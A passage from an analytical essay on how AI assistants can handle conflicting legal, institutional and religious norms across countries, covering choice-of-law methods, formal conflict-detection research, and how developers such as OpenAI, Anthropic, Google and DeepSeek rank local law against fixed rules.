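| Turning at a red light | Forbidden (4) | Allowed (1) | Don't turn, because the ban has greater force |

The second result shows how this method differs from choice of law. The vehicle would obey the British ban even on an American road, where British traffic law has no force. Waiting could annoy the drivers behind the vehicle, but it would break no US law, because US drivers are allowed but not required to turn.

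Designers may accept that inconvenience to avoid changing more of the vehicle than necessary. Yu and colleagues describe three principles for this decision. "Minimal Adjustment" adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps the original country's rules where the two don't conflict. "Maximum Consistency" aligns the vehicle fully with the country that has priority. "Caution First" keeps every requirement from both countries that doesn't conflict. They illustrate the system with one case built on eight pairs of rules, with the target country given as an input. They did not test it in a vehicle.

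### An assistant without a court

A hospital's assistant has no dispute body, as a marketplace does, and no single location, as a vehicle does. No law gives it jurisdiction over the nurse's question, and neither she nor the hospital has agreed to be bound by its answer. It could start from the choice-of-law rules of the deployer's country, the user's country or the country of the people affected. None of these works tested an assistant, so the table's assessments are inferences from the court cases and models.

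| Starting point | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's legal order | Workplace policies and duties that fall on the deployer | The deployer could set up in a lenient country, and people elsewhere lose the protection of their own law |
| The user's legal order | Advice about the user's own rights | The user's country may have no authority over the effects on others |
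| The affected person's legal order | Actions such as publishing a text or sending a patient's records | The affected people may be unknown or live in many countries with incompatible rules |

In the Yahoo case, starting from the deployer's legal order would lead to US law, and from the affected people's to French law. But if the affected people's law always prevailed, a website that anyone could read would have to comply with the strictest country's law. The Paris court's observation about French advertisements suggests a narrower rule, under which a country's law counts when the company knowingly addresses people there.

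The starting point matters less when countries share choice-of-law rules. If the nurse lived in Austria and worked in Germany, an assistant that started from either country would apply Rome I and normally arrive at German employment law. An assistant used across the EU could rely on those shared rules for many questions about contracts. It would have no shared rules to apply to a dispute between France and the United States over online speech.

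When the assistant gives advice, it can predict which court would hear a dispute and which law that court would apply, instead of imagining itself as the court. For the nurse's question about leave, that is probably a German labour court applying German law. If several courts could hear the case, the assistant can tell her that the outcome may depend on where she sues.

When the assistant acts, it has to do more than predict. Before it sends a patient's records to Switzerland, it has to check both the law that binds the hospital and the law that protects the patient, because both may apply. Overriding mandatory provisions are a better model for this than party choice, because the nurse and the hospital can't waive the patient's rights by agreement.

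Two AI agents could also reproduce the Farkas case. Suppose the hospital's agent is instructed to follow the recipient's rules on record format, while the Swiss clinic's agent is instructed to follow the sender's. A loop check would stop them from referring the question to each other indefinitely. But if each agent accepted a referral back to its own rules, the hospital's agent would use the German format and the clinic's would expect the Swiss one. The hospital and the clinic would have to agree beforehand on whose instructions to start from, such as the sender's.

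The method helps least with norms that don't come from a state. A ward's custom has no choice-of-law rules that refer to German law or accept a referral from it. Parties to a commercial contract can agree that an arbitrator will apply non-state rules, but the nurse and her colleagues haven't made such an agreement.

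## Detecting and resolving conflicts between norms that apply together

Once a court has selected French law for a dispute, it can usually leave Hungarian law aside, but people and companies often can't set aside one of the norms that apply to them. Suppose the nurse's faith forbids work on the Sabbath and her contract puts her on a Friday evening shift. Even if German law governs the contract, she is still bound by the religious rule. An assistant that serves her has to notice that both norms bind her, work out whether she can comply with both, and respond sensibly if she can't.

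### Kinds of conflict

When one norm requires an act and another forbids it, a person has to break one of them. If the first norm only permits the act, she can comply with both by not acting. *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) uses "conflict" only for the first case and calls the second an "inconsistency", because nobody has to use a permission. *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) calls the two cases strong and weak conflicts.

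Two obligations can also conflict, even if neither forbids anything. If the hospital requires the nurse to be on the ward at six and her congregation requires her to be at a service at six, she can't do both. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) classifies this as an indirect conflict, which a program can detect only if it has information about how the acts, people or places in the two norms are related.

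*Indirect Normative Conflict*, by Da Silva, Braga and Zahn, gives the example of a rule that attendees must keep silent during talks and another that students may ask questions in class. The rules name different people, acts and settings, and they conflict only because a student is an attendee, a class is a talk, and nobody can ask a question silently. Their program takes such facts from an ontology, a machine-readable description of how the concepts in a field are related. It copies each norm to every group and setting the norm covers, then compares the acts.

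Detecting a conflict depends on knowing whether a norm covers a general act or one way of doing it. Flying and taxiing are both ways for a plane to move, so a ban on moving conflicts with a permission to fly. But a duty to move conflicts with bans on particular methods only if the bans together cover every method. Likewise, a hospital's duty to send a patient's records doesn't conflict with a ban on emailing them if the hospital can use a secure portal.

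### Finding the cases that both norms cover

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, describe a method for finding exactly where two norms overlap. Each norm states who must, may or must not do what, with limits on the details of the act and dates between which the norm is active. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if the pair passes three tests:

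1. Unification: the program can make the two descriptions of agent, role and act identical by filling in their variables. For example, "any nurse" and "nurse Anna" match if the variable in the first takes the value "Anna".
2. Constraint solving: at least one set of values satisfies the limits in both norms.
3. Timing: the periods in which the norms are active overlap.

In their example, one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at grid positions where *X* is between 10 and 50 and *Y* is between 5 and 45. Another forbids deploying the same sensor where *X* is between 5 and 60 and *Y* is between 15 and 40. The descriptions unify, and both sets of limits hold where

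10 ≤ *X* ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ *Y* ≤ 40.

The program removes the conflict by narrowing one norm, here the prohibition, and leaving the other, the obligation, unchanged. For each of the obligation's limits, it makes a separate copy of the prohibition and adds the reverse of that limit to it.

| Obligation's limit | Reversed | What remains of the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| *X* ≥ 10 | *X* < 10 | 5 ≤ *X* < 10 and 15 ≤ *Y* ≤ 40 |
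| *X* ≤ 50 | *X* > 50 | 50 < *X* ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ *Y* ≤ 40 |
| *Y* ≥ 5 | *Y* < 5 | Nothing, since the prohibition starts at *Y* = 15 |
| *Y* ≤ 45 | *Y* > 45 | Nothing, since the prohibition ends at *Y* = 40 |

The two strips that remain replace the original prohibition, which keeps as much of its scope as it can without touching the obligation.

The example treats the obligation as applying at every point in its rectangle. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and acknowledge that an obligation normally requires an act at some point rather than at all of them. An agent that only had to deploy the sensor somewhere in the rectangle could choose a position with *Y* = 10 and comply with both norms without changing either. An assistant that relied on the simple test would wrongly report a conflict between a duty to hold a staff meeting this week and a ban on Friday meetings.

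The method also covers some indirect conflicts. The designer lists the parts of each complex act, and the program applies any norm on the whole act to each part. In the researchers' rescue scenario, a commander has to evacuate stranded aid workers, which involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to them and lifting them out. The duty to evacuate therefore includes a duty to fly, which conflicts with a ban on flying in bad weather. This rule is less convincing for prohibitions, because it would turn a ban on evacuating the workers into a ban on gathering intelligence about them.

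The commander can resolve the conflict in two ways. One is to exempt this flight from the flying ban. The other is to ask a partner force, whose helicopters aren't affected by the weather, to do the rescue. The partner needs intelligence about the area, which the commander's rules forbid sharing, so this option requires an exception to the sharing ban. The program presents both options and leaves the choice to people. Leaving it to them is prudent because an exception to the flying ban would remove the conflict from the database without making the flight safer.

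Narrowing can split a norm into many pieces. If a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* limits, and the program narrows the new norm every time, it could end up with *cⁿ* pieces, or more than a million for four limits and ten norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely, since a new norm will rarely conflict with all the others. Gaertner and colleagues show that checking in advance that a system of interacting activities can never produce a conflict is computationally intractable, and propose resolving conflicts as they arise instead.

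### Which norm to narrow

The calculation doesn't determine which norm should give way. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a separate matter and leave it out of their paper, *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*.

Suppose the nurse's shift runs from 14:00 to 22:00 on Friday, and her faith forbids work from 18:00 on Friday to 19:00 on Saturday. The norms overlap from 18:00 to 22:00. If the program narrows the religious ban, the ban starts at 22:00 and she works the full shift. If it narrows the duty to work, her shift ends at 18:00. Either change makes the assistant's records consistent without changing what her congregation or her manager will expect on Friday evening.

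Designers of a single system can give the program policies for choosing. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' notation, a policy π = ⟨ω, ω′, Γ⟩ means that norm ω gives way to norm ω′ when the conditions in the set Γ hold. If *t* and *t*′ are the dates on which the two norms were issued, the policy

⟨ω, ω′, {*t* < *t*′}⟩

makes the older norm give way to the newer one.

### Conflicts that a sequence of events produces

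Some conflicts arise only after certain events. A hospital and a data-protection law may agree about a patient's file until somebody asks for a copy. Li's method searches for sequences of events that lead to such conflicts. It builds on InstAL, the language described earlier in which events start and end permissions, powers and obligations, and covers three ways in which institutions can govern the same people:

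- Coordinated institutions keep their own rules and records, and each responds separately to the same events.
- Interacting institutions also affect one another. A set of bridge rules specifies when an event in one institution counts as an event in another, or starts or ends a norm there.
- Merged institutions give up their separate rules and form one new institution.

The nurse's church, hospital and ward mostly resemble coordinated institutions.

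To find conflicts, the program runs a sequence of events through every institution and compares the results after each event. It reports a weak conflict if one institution permits an act that another doesn't, and a strong conflict if one requires an act that another doesn't permit. A user can supply the sequence. In *Detecting conflicts in legal systems*, Li, Balke and colleagues (2013) argue that individuals usually want to know whether one course of action has different legal consequences in different places, rather than every way the laws differ.

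The program can also generate all possible sequences up to a chosen length. With ten possible events and seven steps, there are ten million sequences. A seven-step search would miss any conflict that takes eight steps to develop.

### EU privacy law against US surveillance law

*Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known application of the method and illustrates it with European privacy law. Li's thesis sets out the full model, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) asks Facebook Ireland for data on two users, Bob and Alice, and three institutions interpret the request.

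| Institution | What sharing the data counts as | Simplified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Ireland | Sharing | Permitted if the requester is trusted or the user approves |
| US surveillance law | Collecting data | Permitted and required if the user is of interest and the requester is a security agency |
| EU privacy law | Exporting data | Not permitted unless the requester provides adequate protection |

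In the model, Facebook trusts the NSA, and nothing shows that the NSA provides adequate protection. Bob is of interest to US surveillance, but Alice isn't. In the seven-event test sequence, the NSA requests Bob's data and then Alice's. Facebook asks each of them for approval, and only Alice gives it. Facebook then shares both sets of data.

At the first request, the program reports two weak conflicts over Bob's data, because Facebook's rules and US law both permit sharing it while EU law doesn't. It also reports a strong conflict, because US law requires the sharing. When Facebook hands over the data, it fulfils its US duty, which ends the strong conflict, but it breaches EU law.

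The bridge rules also create a conflict inside Facebook's own institution. At the first request, EU law withdraws Facebook's permission to share Bob's data, while US law grants that permission and adds a duty. Facebook's records could then contain only one of these results, so comparing the final records might miss the conflict. For interacting institutions, the program therefore also compares which norms the rules start and end at each step.

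The results for Alice show how simplified rules can mislead. The model records a breach of EU law when Facebook shares her data, even though she has approved the sharing, because its EU rule checks only for adequate protection. It also records a breach of US surveillance law, because InstAL treats anything that an institution hasn't permitted as a violation, and the US rules never permit the sharing, since Alice isn't of interest. A lawyer would have to check both findings against the actual laws before relying on them.

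### Rewriting one of the laws

Li's program goes on to propose changes that would remove the conflicts. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. The conflicts serve as negative examples, outcomes that the revised rules must not produce. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user ranks the institutions. In each conflict, the program keeps the higher-ranked institution's rules and may revise the lower-ranked one's.
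2. The program marks every condition in the revisable rules as something it could delete, and lists the conditions it could add.
3. It looks for combinations of these edits that prevent the conflict.
4. It prefers the combination with the fewest edits, to keep the revised rules close to the originals.

Suppose a rule permits sharing if the requester provides adequate protection. Deleting that condition broadens the permission, while adding "and the user approves" narrows it. Either change counts as one edit.

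Li works out the Facebook case under two rankings. If US law ranks first, the program revises EU law to permit sharing whenever the data are of interest to US surveillance, even without adequate protection. It also adds a condition to a bridge rule so that EU law no longer withdraws Facebook's permission in such cases. If EU law ranks first, US law has to change instead. Under both rankings, Facebook adapts its rules to the higher-ranked law. The user, not the program, decides which law ranks first.

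The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a revision changes. Deleting the words "adequate protection" from a privacy rule is a small edit, but it removes the rule's main safeguard. In an earlier summary of the project, also titled *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, Li acknowledges that some proposed revisions aren't sensible. Li also suggests ranking individual norms instead of whole institutions, which would let a designer protect one EU rule without putting all EU law first.

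Automatic revision of norms suits legislators better than it suits an assistant. In *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation*, Li, Balke and colleagues consider regulations that no longer fit because a superior law has changed. There, it is already settled which law takes precedence, and the people who receive the proposed revision can enact it. An assistant cannot change EU law, so if it revised that law in its own records, the records would be wrong.

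### Why the priority rules need a shared ranking

Lawyers have three traditional rules for choosing between conflicting norms. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails; under *lex posterior*, the later norm; and under *lex specialis*, the more specific one. According to Santos and colleagues' survey, most methods for resolving conflicts in multi-agent systems rank the norms by priority, and several use these three rules. Other methods adjust the norms, for example by narrowing them.

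All three rules work well within one legal order. They fail between separate communities. Michaels made this point about the first two, and the Facebook case illustrates it for all three:

- The higher-authority rule has nothing to apply to, because neither the EU nor the US accepts the other's legislature as its superior.
- Under the later-law rule, the US Congress could override EU privacy law by re-enacting its own statute, and the EU could reverse the result by re-enacting its law a month later.
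- The specific-law rule needs one norm's scope to lie inside the other's. The US rule is specific about who is under surveillance and the EU rule about who receives the data, so neither is simply an exception to the other.

Even when one norm's scope lies inside another's, the more specific norm isn't necessarily an exception to the general one. In Kollingbaum and colleagues' example, one norm forbids moving block *a*, and another permits moving it if it stands on block *r*. The permission looks like an exception because a single designer wrote both norms for one system. A ward's custom is also more specific than the hospital's policy, but it counts as an exception only if the hospital has agreed to it.

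Vasconcelos and colleagues express the higher-authority rule through a ranking of roles, such as commander over lieutenant over sergeant, which can leave some pairs of roles unordered. When no policy covers a conflict, their program by default narrows the new norm and leaves existing norms unchanged. For an assistant with norms from unranked communities, the outcome of such a conflict would depend on which norms an engineer loaded first. If German rules went in first, the program would narrow any Swiss rules that conflicted with them.

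Some methods in the survey use the agent's own motives instead of a shared ranking. One compares the agent's motivation to follow the first norm and break the second with its motivation to do the reverse. The hospital assistant's answer would then depend on whether the nurse, the hospital or the developer supplied the motives. Joyce (2025), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, addresses how to choose which norms to follow when many conflict, but this still requires a standard for what makes one selection better than another. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and that the work they surveyed had paid almost no attention to ethical aspects of resolving conflicts.

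### Conflicting precedents and the ranking of courts

Courts in common-law countries such as England must follow certain earlier decisions, and these precedents can also conflict. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) develop a formal logic for such conflicts. They intend it as a basis for checking whether a machine-learning system that predicts judgments respects precedent.

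Their introductory example concerns stolen trade secrets. Two facts favour the plaintiff: it took security measures, and the defendant deceived it. Two others favour the defendant: competitors could reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

| Case | Security measures | Deceit | Reverse-engineerable | Disclosed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Plaintiff |
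| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Defendant |
| New case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

The new case adds deceit to the facts of case 1, which the plaintiff won, so the plaintiff's claim is even stronger here. It also adds disclosure to the facts of case 2, which the defendant won, so the defence is stronger too. The two precedents therefore support opposite outcomes, and the facts alone can't settle the conflict.

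The logic adds the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it, and the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. If the Court of Appeal had decided case 1 and the High Court case 2, a later judge in the High Court would follow case 1. If the Supreme Court had decided both, the later ruling would prevail, because the model assumes that the Supreme Court may overrule itself. The model excludes county court decisions because they don't bind other courts.

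This works because all the courts belong to one hierarchy. Di Florio and colleagues specify that courts with no hierarchical relation don't bind each other. A modeler could enter a German and a French court without ranking them, but then neither court's decisions would bind the other in the logic, and it couldn't resolve a disagreement between them.

### When the stricter norm is enough

An assistant can choose what to do or advise, but it can't change EU law, a hospital's policy or a religious rule. When such norms conflict, one tempting policy is to follow the stricter one.

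The policy is easy to test by listing the set *C*(*N*) of options that comply with each norm *N*. Norm *A* is at least as strict as norm *B* if every option that complies with *A* also complies with *B*, meaning *C*(*A*) is a subset of *C*(*B*).

| Conflict | Complies with the first norm | Complies with the second norm | Complies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission against prohibition | Act or refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
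| Obligation against prohibition | Act | Refrain | Nothing |

When one norm permits an act and another prohibits it, a system can follow the stricter norm, the prohibition, and comply with both. This policy can't resolve a conflict between a norm that requires an act and one that prohibits it, because neither is stricter and no option complies with both.

In the Facebook case, the company could satisfy both its own rules and EU law by not sharing Bob's data, because its own rules permit sharing but don't require it. But US law does require it, so the company would breach US law by refusing or EU law by sharing. Calling either law "stricter" would only hide the fact that the company is choosing between them.

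The same test works for quantities. If one policy requires at least four weeks' notice of leave and another at least six, six weeks satisfies both. If one law requires a clinic to keep a record for at least ten years and another requires it to delete the record within five, no period satisfies both. Two norms can also be compatible when neither is stricter. For example, meeting on any day from Monday to Thursday satisfies both a duty to meet this week and a ban on Friday meetings. It therefore makes more sense to look for an option that complies with both norms than to ask which is stricter.

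Following the stricter norm can deprive people of their rights. Suppose German law lets a nurse refuse a shift and her hospital's policy forbids it. She would comply with both by working, but if the law overrides the policy, she would be giving up a protected freedom for a rule that doesn't bind her. Following the stricter norm is safer for an assistant's own acts than for its advice. An assistant may reasonably decline to share a file when one norm allows sharing it and another forbids it. When it advises the nurse, it should tell her about the permission as well as the ban.

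### Splitting the output, declining and escalating

None of these methods tests what an assistant should do when no option satisfies every norm, but the same analysis shows where three common responses would work.

Splitting the output by audience helps when the norms concern different recipients. Yahoo could have hidden Nazi memorabilia from users in France and shown it to users in the United States, so that the French ban and the US permission applied to separate displays. Splitting can even reconcile an obligation with a prohibition, as when one country requires a notice that another bans. However, it depends on the system identifying its audience correctly, which Yahoo could do only imperfectly. Splitting can't help with Bob's data, because both laws govern the same transfer to the same recipient. It can't help the nurse either, because her conflict is over how to spend a single Friday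 evening.

Declining to act satisfies a prohibition but not an obligation. If the hospital has a legal duty to send a patient's records to Switzerland by Friday and its assistant declines to send them, the hospital breaks that duty when the deadline passes. Declining to give advice is different, because the duty usually falls on the user, not the assistant. But the nurse would still have to decide about her shift, and she would have less information without the assistant's advice.

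Escalating means passing the decision to a person. The conflict remains, but a person may have options that the assistant lacks, such as asking for a waiver, challenging an order in court or accepting responsibility for breaking one of the norms. The options depend on who receives the request. A ward manager may be able to move the nurse's shift so that she can comply with both her contract and her faith. But the manager can't release the hospital from a duty under German or Swiss law, so a conflict over patient records should go to the hospital's lawyers or its data-protection officer.

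An escalated request should identify the two norms, who issued each, the act on which they conflict and the earliest deadline. It also has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it, which for the Friday shift means while a swap is still possible, before the hospital finalizes the roster. The assistant also needs an instruction for what to do if nobody replies in time, and any such instruction puts one norm ahead of the other, as a developer's own ranking of norms would.

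## How AI developers rank local norms against fixed rules

A company that trains one model for users in many countries has to decide in advance which rules give way to which. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, its rules for its models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, which no message can change.
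2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for example by age.
3. Developer: instructions from a business that builds a product on the model. OpenAI calls these businesses developers, but the hospital in the nurse's case would be a deployer.
4. User: requests from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

OpenAI also sets defaults at the developer and user levels, which only an explicit instruction can override. The table gives examples of the ranking from the Spec and from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

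| Conflict | What prevails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root rule against deployer | Root rule | A library's assistant won't print a whole book, although the library told it to |
| Deployer against user | Deployer | A maths tutor keeps giving hints after a pupil demands the solution |
| User against a default | User | The model mocks a user who asks it to |
| Context against a guideline | Context | A user asks for realistic pirate talk, so the model may swear |

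Text that the model retrieves or a user quotes has no authority unless an instruction gives it some. For example, if a hospital tells its assistant to apply the roster policy, the policy has the same authority as the deployer's other instructions, but if the assistant just finds the policy in a folder, it should treat it as information.

Local law and local custom have no level of their own. Law affects the model's behavior partly through the root rules, which are meant to stop the model from breaking laws. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's version of 29 October 2026 gave more emphasis to "violating applicable laws" as a reason for root rules. A hospital therefore can't instruct the model to act illegally. But another root rule forbids the model to act as an enforcer of law or morality. The model could tell the nurse that her manager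 seems to be breaching employment law, but it shouldn't report the manager on its own initiative.

Local custom ranks much lower than fixed rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October 2026 revision added a default on following relevant social norms. Users and deployers can still change most of the Spec's rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). If the hospital tells its assistant to send every request for leave to the manager, that instruction outranks the ward's custom of finding a colleague first. The assistant could still mention the custom, since the instruction doesn't forbid it.

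Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict. Inaction can satisfy two prohibitions, but not a principle that requires the model to act.

### OpenAI's localisation policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, explains how far the company would adapt its models to individual countries. It sets out two groups of commitments. The first covers every deployment, including versions built with governments under the OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI won't let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation, for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life, and commits to protecting users' privacy.

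The second group covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to reliable safety-critical information. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If OpenAI is legally required to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

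The October 2025 Spec bars localisation from overriding any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Objectivity is a user-level principle, so the rule protects it, but the exemption also applies to it, which limits the promise about facts.

Suppose a country outlaws criticism of its ruler, and a user there asks ChatGPT to assess the ruler's economic record. OpenAI may have ChatGPT answer in local idioms and a respectful tone. It must not leave out the ruler's failures merely because the government would prefer that. But if the law forbids mentioning them, OpenAI may leave them out and attach a notice. The user then gets an unbalanced answer and knows that something is missing, but doesn't know what it is.

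The exemption for legal compliance covers any law, whether it is a privacy statute passed by an elected parliament or a ruler's decree against criticism. Its main limit is the first group of commitments, which has no exception for local law, so OpenAI's models may not carry out mass surveillance even if a statute orders it. The boundary is less clear for a ban on information about a minority, because OpenAI would have to decide whether withholding the information amounts to "exclusion" or "persecution".

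The exemption probably still stands. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 Spec with its predecessor and found the red-line principles, which contain the exemption, unchanged.

The second group of commitments also has a narrower reach than readers of the February policy might expect. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that use its programming interface and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these principles. In March 2026 OpenAI repeated a pledge never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the pledge again covered only its own products, such as ChatGPT. Deployers can override the objectivity default with an explicit instruction. A ministry that built its own service on the model could therefore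 ask for a particular political viewpoint, as long as it stayed within the fixed rules and OpenAI's usage policies.

### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI has confirmed one national pilot by name, in Estonia, where it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. In its February policy, OpenAI gives no results from the pilot and says only that it is exploring pilots with other countries.

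A curriculum is a selection of facts, especially in history. A tutor that follows one closely could leave out something that a student elsewhere would learn, even if no law required the omission. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions, so the promise about the balance of facts may apply less strictly to it than to the consumer product.

Less is certain about the United Arab Emirates. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on a version for the country with G42, an AI company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. The claims in the report have different sources:

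- OpenAI officials told the news site Semafor that the version was for the government's use.
- Unnamed people familiar with the work said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. The details were still under discussion.
- One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. This is a report of what the government wanted, not of what OpenAI agreed to.

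Albergotti also reported that the global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where local law restricts an answer. The article's example of such a notice, about a question on gay rights, describes what might happen in some country in the future, so it isn't evidence of a restriction in the UAE.

If the government version goes ahead as described, it will be a deployment for an organisation, so the consumer commitments won't automatically apply. OpenAI reportedly adapts its models to countries by training existing ones further rather than building new ones. The March pledge about system messages doesn't mention that method. A change made in training is also harder for outsiders to find than an instruction, because there is no separate text to request. OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating, since an investment firm backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October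 2025.

### Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The January 2026 version of the constitution has a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Deployers can restrict or adjust most other behaviour, but they can't turn Claude against its users, for instance by having it discriminate against them illegally. Anthropic treats the rule of law as one of several values that Claude should weigh. It also wants conscience to serve as a backstop if the law degrades and permits something morally catastrophic. On custom, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

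This makes Claude better able to resist an unjust law, at least in extreme cases, but its response to an ordinary disputed law is harder to predict. OpenAI decides in advance whether to comply with a law and tells the user.

Google's published rules mostly cover what people may do with its models. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) forbids users to break applicable law and allows exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. Businesses that build on Gemini, Google's family of models, can adjust filters for categories such as harassment and hate speech, but can't switch off protections against core harms such as child endangerment. A business can therefore allow for local customs by adjusting filters, but they are a crude tool for this because one setting can't treat a joke as acceptable between friends and insulting to an elder.

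The Chinese state sets the highest-ranking rules for the developer DeepSeek. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and respect social morality. They also prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. A technical standard issued in 2024 turned these duties into a test. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about Chinese customs and ethnic groups.

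The measures exempt services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could in principle train a separate model for users abroad. If it instead releases the weights of a single model, users abroad get a model shaped by Chinese law. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models it tested. The centre may be biased because it belongs to a rival government, but it's plausible that one country's law affects a model's answers in other countries. The same would be true of a model trained to satisfy American law.

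### Whether models follow the policies

A published ranking describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe the behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and it gives several reasons why its models fall short of it. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models still didn't fully reflect the Spec.

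OpenAI tests whether its models follow its Model Spec using Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by rules written after their release. *SpecEval*, an outside audit from 2025, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the companies' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

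Neither tests localisation directly. An auditor would have to ask the same question from two countries, only one of which restricts the answer, and compare the responses. Both should contain the same facts except where the law requires an omission, and the model should tell the user about every omission. The auditor would need to repeat each question many times, because the model's answers vary. The auditor would also have to check for unnecessary omissions, since a model trained to avoid one illegal statement may avoid the whole subject.

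### When the community disputes its own law

A country's law often doesn't express the norms of the people who live there, though all these rankings treat it as if it did. A ban on discussing homosexuality applies to gay citizens who had no part in making it, and a ban on criticising a monarch also silences people who want to repeal the ban. A developer that complies with such a law takes the legislator's side in a dispute within the community.

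The main argument for uniform limits is that they protect people whose own government won't protect them and who can't negotiate with OpenAI as a government can. Uniform limits also help the company refuse governments' requests, because once it has censored political speech for one state, it will find it harder to tell the next that this is impossible.

The opposing argument is that a US company wrote the uniform limit. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should assume that a user has the goals of an "average, reasonable human being" unless something suggests otherwise. But most of the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested defaulted to their own representation of American norms. The Spec also commits the model to intellectual freedom, including the freedom to hear ideas. Many societies share that value but limit it differently from American law. A developer that ignored all local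 restrictions on speech would override the French ban in the Yahoo case as well as the monarch's ban.

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association's executive board made a similar argument, warning against a declaration based only on the values of Western Europe and America. This objection has more force against a company's rules than against the Declaration, whose drafters included philosophers from China and Lebanon. It can also help rulers who claim to speak for a culture while punishing members who disagree.

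International human rights law offers a test between obeying every local law and ignoring them all. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary for a purpose such as protecting other people's rights or public order. The test allows some restrictions that American free-speech law does not. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee applied it and found that France could convict a man for denying the Holocaust. A ban on all criticism of a ruler would almost certainly fail the test.

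A developer could therefore adopt a rule to follow local restrictions that pass this test and refuse the others. But China and the UAE have not ratified the Covenant, so both could object that the company was holding them to a treaty they never accepted. Somebody would also have to apply the test to each law, and if the company's lawyers did it, a private firm would be reviewing the legislation of sovereign states. Partly for this reason, some proposals would move such decisions outside companies.

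Refusing to comply can also harm users, because a government can block the service and its citizens then lose help with homework, medicine and work as well as with politics. For many of them, a restricted chatbot with a notice about what it leaves out may be better than none, provided the notice is honest and they can look elsewhere. A notice that names the law would be more useful than one that only mentions "legal requirements", because users could find out whether people in their country are challenging that law in court. If the challenge succeeds, the developer should end the omission.

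## Updating when a community's norms change

An enacted change to a norm is a decision by someone with the power to add, remove or alter it, such as a court striking down a restriction on speech in a dated, published ruling. Drift is a gradual change in what people do and punish. A hospital ward's custom about shift swaps can disappear this way, without anyone deciding to end it, as nurses stop looking for replacements and their colleagues stop minding. An assistant can read about an enacted change, though it may struggle to work out what else the change affects. It has to infer drift from behaviour, and a few people breaking a rule can look much like the community having abandoned it.

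### Belief revision and repeal

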